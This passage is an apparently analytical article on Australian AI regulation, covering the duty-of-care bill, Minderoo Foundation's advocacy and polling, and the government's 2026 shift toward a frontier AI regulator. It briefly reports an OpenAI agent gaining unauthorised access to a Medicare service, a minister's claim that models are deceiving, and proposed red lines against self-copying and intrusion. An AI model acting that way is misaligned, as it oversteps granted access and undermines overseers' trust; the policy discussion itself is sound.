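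The federal opposition attacked the duty of care as a threat to free speech. Its leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, said that vaguely defined harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and that American companies would bear a disproportionate share of the burden.

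To get the bill through the Senate, where no party has a majority, the government accepted amendments from the Greens that strengthened this objection. The amendments raised the proposed maximum fine from AU$109 million (US$72 million) to 5% of a company's global revenue. For a company that earns US$100 billion a year, that is US$5 billion, about 70 times the original maximum. A platform loses very little by deleting a borderline post, so the risk of such a large fine gives it good reason to delete too much.

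Supporters can reply that much of the Act concerns design, and that letting users turn off an algorithmic feed or requiring a yearly risk assessment censors nobody. The bill also excluded some material from the duty, and the Senate committee looked at how this would affect public health, public interest and religious material. These replies are stronger for scams and addictive features than for lawful posts that someone might consider harmful. For those posts, a lot will depend on how the regulator interprets "seriously harmful", and a private right to sue would make platforms even more cautious.

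## Binding AI rules or existing law

Privacy law covers AI that handles personal information, and the duty of care covers AI that is part of an online service. Since 2023 the federal government has been deciding whether AI needs binding rules of its own, and it has changed direction twice. Minderoo wants "clear, enforceable rules", as Calabrese wrote for the foundation in early 2026. But the foundation is not known to have endorsed a particular bill or said which organisations the rules should bind.

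### The guardrails proposal

In mid-2023 the industry department published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI and asked for comments by 26 July. Good Ancestors Policy, an advocacy group, coordinated submissions and an open letter asking the minister, Ed Husic, to take AI safety seriously (*Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously*, 2023). There is no known Minderoo submission to this consultation or to the department's next one, in 2024.

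The government accepted in January 2024 that existing law did too little to prevent AI harms. That September it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or use high-risk AI. The guardrails would require these organisations to test their systems, manage risks, check data quality and make sure a person could intervene. Organisations would also have to tell people when AI was making decisions about them, let them challenge the results, keep records and have their compliance assessed. The government offered three options for making the guardrails law: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that existing laws would draw on, or pass a single AI Act.

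The Voluntary AI Safety Standard came out at the same time and was almost identical, except that nobody had to follow it. Although Minderoo made no submissions, its grantee HTI helped to develop the standard with its support. A company that followed the standard would have met most of the proposed law's requirements, so Minderoo's description of it as a step toward enforceable regulation was reasonable in 2024. That description became harder to defend in December 2025, when the government left the mandatory version out of its National AI Plan.

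### From red lines to adoption

A few weeks before the guardrails proposal, the 32 guests at Minderoo's summit spent a weekend discussing AI's harms and who holds power over it. According to the draft summary that eSafety released, participants broadly agreed that a very small group of technology companies had disproportionate influence. They also thought AI had supported the "routine breaching" of human rights and of consumer, privacy and other laws.

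They developed three proposals. A public observatory would collect evidence of actual harms and ask citizens what they wanted done. Regulators would get help to enforce existing laws, because they were "outgunned and under-resourced". Before putting an AI system on the market, developers would have to show that it would not cross "red lines", such as copying itself, giving advice on weapons of mass destruction or breaking into other computer systems.

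Helping regulators is compatible with relying on existing law, since it assumes the law is adequate but weakly enforced. The red lines would need a demanding new law. Testers can find misbehaviour in a model but can't yet rule it out, so a regulator that insisted on proof "with high confidence" might keep the most capable models off the market.

Minderoo set up SafeAI in late 2025 to ask how Australia could get the benefits of AI with the right safeguards in place. The campaign's main event was the roundtable of May 2026. After the duty of care and privacy reform, Minderoo Foundation lists five more priorities from the discussion:

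- **The AI Safety Institute** should start work quickly, with more resources and "enforcement capability".
- **Clear rules on training AI with creative work** should give creators a fair share and investors some certainty.
- **A data centre strategy** should use Australia's land, political stability and renewable energy to attract investment.
- **A testing industry** should check AI models against Australian laws and values before deployment, particularly in sectors like healthcare and finance, and sell its services abroad.
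- **Leadership in the Indo-Pacific** should include endorsing an international AI treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

None of the seven priorities mentions the mandatory guardrails or an AI Act. The closest thing to the guardrails is testing before deployment, but the write-up doesn't specify whether this would be mandatory for developers.

The emphasis has changed since 2024. The summit's organisers had grounded the discussion in "human experience and human rights", and its guests settled on the slogan "Shifting The Power From Machines To Humanity". The roundtable write-up has "Unlocking adoption" in its title and mentions human rights only in the name of the treaty. Three of its seven priorities are about building Australian industry and influence.

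This is probably due in part to the audience. The summit was private, whereas the roundtable was a chance to persuade ministers who wanted AI to raise productivity. Minderoo Foundation has added an economic argument for safeguards, but it still argues from harm as well. On its 2026 AI page, it warns that unregulated AI could widen inequality and endanger children, and compares delay to the slow response to asbestos and lead paint.

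The data centre strategy could benefit Andrew Forrest's renewable energy businesses and CDC, a data centre company whose government relations adviser attended the roundtable.

### What the polls show

Minderoo relies heavily on opinion polls to argue for stronger rules. Minderoo Foundation's *AI* (2025) reports six focus groups and an online survey of 2,004 adults, which the polling firm Talbot Mills Research ran in August 2025. The survey offered three approaches to regulation:

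- strict rules that limit risk, "even if it slows innovation"
- a balanced approach, with "clear rules to protect people, but still allow innovation"
- minimal rules, which "let the market decide and only regulate if issues arise".

The balanced approach was chosen by 61%, strict rules by 28% and minimal rules by 4%. The pollsters then asked only the balanced group which way they leaned, "even if only slightly". Adding these answers to the original strict and minimal groups gave 64% for strict rules and 26% for minimal.

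Since 28% had chosen strict rules outright, the other 36 points came from the 61% who had preferred balance. Talbot Mills repeated the questions with 2,010 people in January 2026, which is where Minderoo's more recent figure of 69% comes from. The same subtraction works for both surveys, give or take a point for rounding:

| Answer | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict rules | 28% | 36% |
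| Balanced, leaning strict | 36% | 33% |
| Balanced, leaning minimal | 22% | 17% |
| Minimal rules | 4% | 5% |
| Unsure in the end | 11% | 9% |

Minderoo Foundation's summary of the January results, *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), states that 69% "now favour the stricter approach". This is true only of the forced-choice question, and just over a third wanted strict rules when they could choose something else.

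Still, outright support for strict rules rose by eight points in six months, which is more than sampling error would explain. It is less clear how firmly people hold this view. Talbot Mills asked the question again near the end of the August survey, and the few minutes of questions about AI in between had raised support from 28% to 35%, almost as much as it rose over the following six months.

The wording favours the balanced option, which offers both protection and innovation with no stated drawback. The minimal option has no stated benefit, so it was bound to do badly in a forced choice. The majority for regulation still seems real, because it also appeared in a fairer question in the August survey that gave an argument for each side. There, 59% wanted heavy regulation because of the risks to jobs, creative industries and education, while 31% thought government involvement would stifle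 AI's benefits.

The result that best supports binding law has had less attention. When respondents were asked what kind of controls Australia needed, 27% chose enforceable laws, 57% chose laws together with guidelines, and 11% thought guidelines were enough. So 84% wanted law of some kind. But the survey had no question about whether existing laws would be enough, and only 32% of respondents believed the government had any laws in place to manage AI's risks. Someone who wanted "enforceable laws" might be content with better enforcement of the Privacy Act.

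All 15 specific measures on the list had between 76% and 89% support, which is so high that it is hard to learn much from the results. Limiting AI's development and use until safeguards are in place, an idea close to the Human Rights Commission's moratorium, had 82%. Making employers consult and retrain staff had 85%, though it had been the least popular of four ideas in the focus groups, where people had time to think about the burden on small businesses.

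AI is not a priority for most voters either. Talbot Mills asked 2,004 people to name the key issue facing Australia in one word, and only one mentioned AI. When it asked people to rate ten mostly technology-related issues, AI came seventh, with 69% calling it important. Digital privacy came first with 88%, which may be why privacy reform did well at the roundtable.

Talbot Mills was also advising Minderoo on how to campaign. It saw "clear opportunities for Minderoo to articulate a role for the government" and said the "most fruitful territory" was children and young people. The firm advertises its ability to design interventions that shift public opinion. This is a reason to trust the tables more than the headlines. For example, Calabrese wrote after both surveys that "most" Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, but the figure each time was 46%. The firm's role doesn't make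 the numbers wrong, and Minderoo deserves credit for publishing the advice along with the full questions.

Talbot Mills Research's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (July 2026) repeats the January figures instead of reporting a third survey on regulation, and adds focus groups and a poll of 1,011 people on data centres. The poll is awkward for the roundtable's data centre strategy, as 37% would support a data centre in their area and 40% would oppose it. In the focus groups, people liked the idea of keeping Australian data in Australia, but most were not persuaded that the country would miss out on AI's benefits without local data centres.

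### The case for existing law

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the National AI Plan, argues against a general AI law. Most Australian law is "technology-neutral", so a ban on misleading customers applies whether a person or a chatbot misleads them. Regulators that already know an industry are "best placed" to judge how it uses AI. A Treasury review found that consumer law protects buyers of AI products as well as buyers of anything else, apart from some minor points to clarify. The government can write specific rules for harms that need them, such as non-consensual deepfakes.

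The Productivity Commission had made a similar argument in its 2025 interim report. It wanted the government to pause the guardrails until it had looked for gaps in existing law, and to treat AI-specific rules as a last resort.

Several academics agreed when the plan came out. In Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025), Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, argued that a legal definition of AI would almost inevitably cover ordinary software. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School thought building on existing law would avoid the gaps and overlaps that laws for new technologies often create.

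This position is compatible with believing that AI can cause harm. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, reported that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, warned in July 2026 that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". His answer was the AI Safety Institute, which he called "a national testing capability". Under the plan, the institute tests systems and advises ministers and regulators, who then decide whether to act.

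The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a law against an outcome is enough to prevent it. Suppose a recruiter's software marks down women who have taken time off to raise children. Discrimination law probably forbids this already, but a rejected applicant may not know that software read her application, let alone why it scored her badly, so she has little reason to complain. The guardrails would have made the recruiter test the software, keep records and tell her it was being used. Existing law falls short more in finding and preventing violations than in what it prohibits, and amending discrimination and privacy law could fix much of this without an AI Act.

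The two sides also disagree about whether rules help or hinder adoption. Minderoo Foundation writes that without trust, "adoption slows and productivity gains are not realised". In the August survey, 68% said clear laws to address bad outcomes would give them at least moderately more trust in AI. But people's behaviour doesn't fit the theory very well, because many evidently use AI without trusting it, at least for recipes and emails. In January, 58% used AI, and the share of users who did so daily had risen from 38% to 41%, even though 63% of all respondents thought AI was moving too fast.

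Minderoo's argument is stronger for businesses and for sensitive uses. Only 43% trusted AI's answers on health, compared with 72% for recipes. The government acknowledges that uncertainty about liability slows business adoption, and a hospital that knows what it must test for may buy a diagnostic tool sooner. But complying with ten new obligations would cost money, and a small firm might decide that the tool isn't worth the paperwork. Whether clarity outweighs cost depends on the details of the rules, which neither the surveys nor the roundtable write-up covered.

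The plan leaves each regulator responsible for enforcing the law on AI in its own field. This works for a bank's loan software, because the financial regulators already supervise the bank. It works much less well for the company that built the underlying model, since a general-purpose model belongs to no particular industry and its developer is usually overseas. The roundtable's participants therefore had reason to ask for an institute with enforcement powers.

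### The Prime Minister's speech and a new regulator

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed the government's approach in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. He promised mandatory national standards for AI, which the government aims to pass by early 2027, according to CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026). He also set up an Office of AI in his own department (Matulionyte, *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*, 2026).

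In its mid-2026 explainer, Minderoo Foundation claims that many of the roundtable's themes "were later reflected" in this speech. As a description of the overlap, this is fair:

- The roundtable wanted AI policy coordinated across government, and the Office of AI is meant to do that.
- It wanted a data centre strategy built around energy, and the government promised to make large data centres underwrite their own new power supply.
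- It wanted a fair share for creators, and the government said that no company should train AI on Australian creative work "without the artist's control", in the words of Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026).

There is little evidence that the roundtable influenced the speech. The government had already refused to give AI companies a copyright exception in the December 2025 plan. The new standards build on its existing Data Centre Expectations, and Talbot Mills was showing focus groups a very similar condition on power supply in May. Minderoo describes the roundtable as "echoing" the speech on copyright, although the speech came two months later. Some influence is possible, because Charlton and the industry minister, Tim Ayres, attended the roundtable and put their names to the government's announcement with Albanese. But they may equally have told the guests what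 they were already planning.

The bigger change came on 10 November, when the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator and "significant penalties" in response to a breach by an OpenAI agent. The agent had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service in June, which is roughly what the 2024 summit's red line on breaking into computer systems was meant to prevent. The government found out only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

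Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, would have to assess risks, report incidents and let third parties evaluate their models, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the rules would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia.

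With the November plan, the government conceded that existing law was not enough for frontier developers, but it did not bring back the guardrails, which would have covered anyone using AI for high-risk purposes. The recruiter with the biased software would probably have no new duties unless the standards due in early 2027 also cover ordinary businesses.
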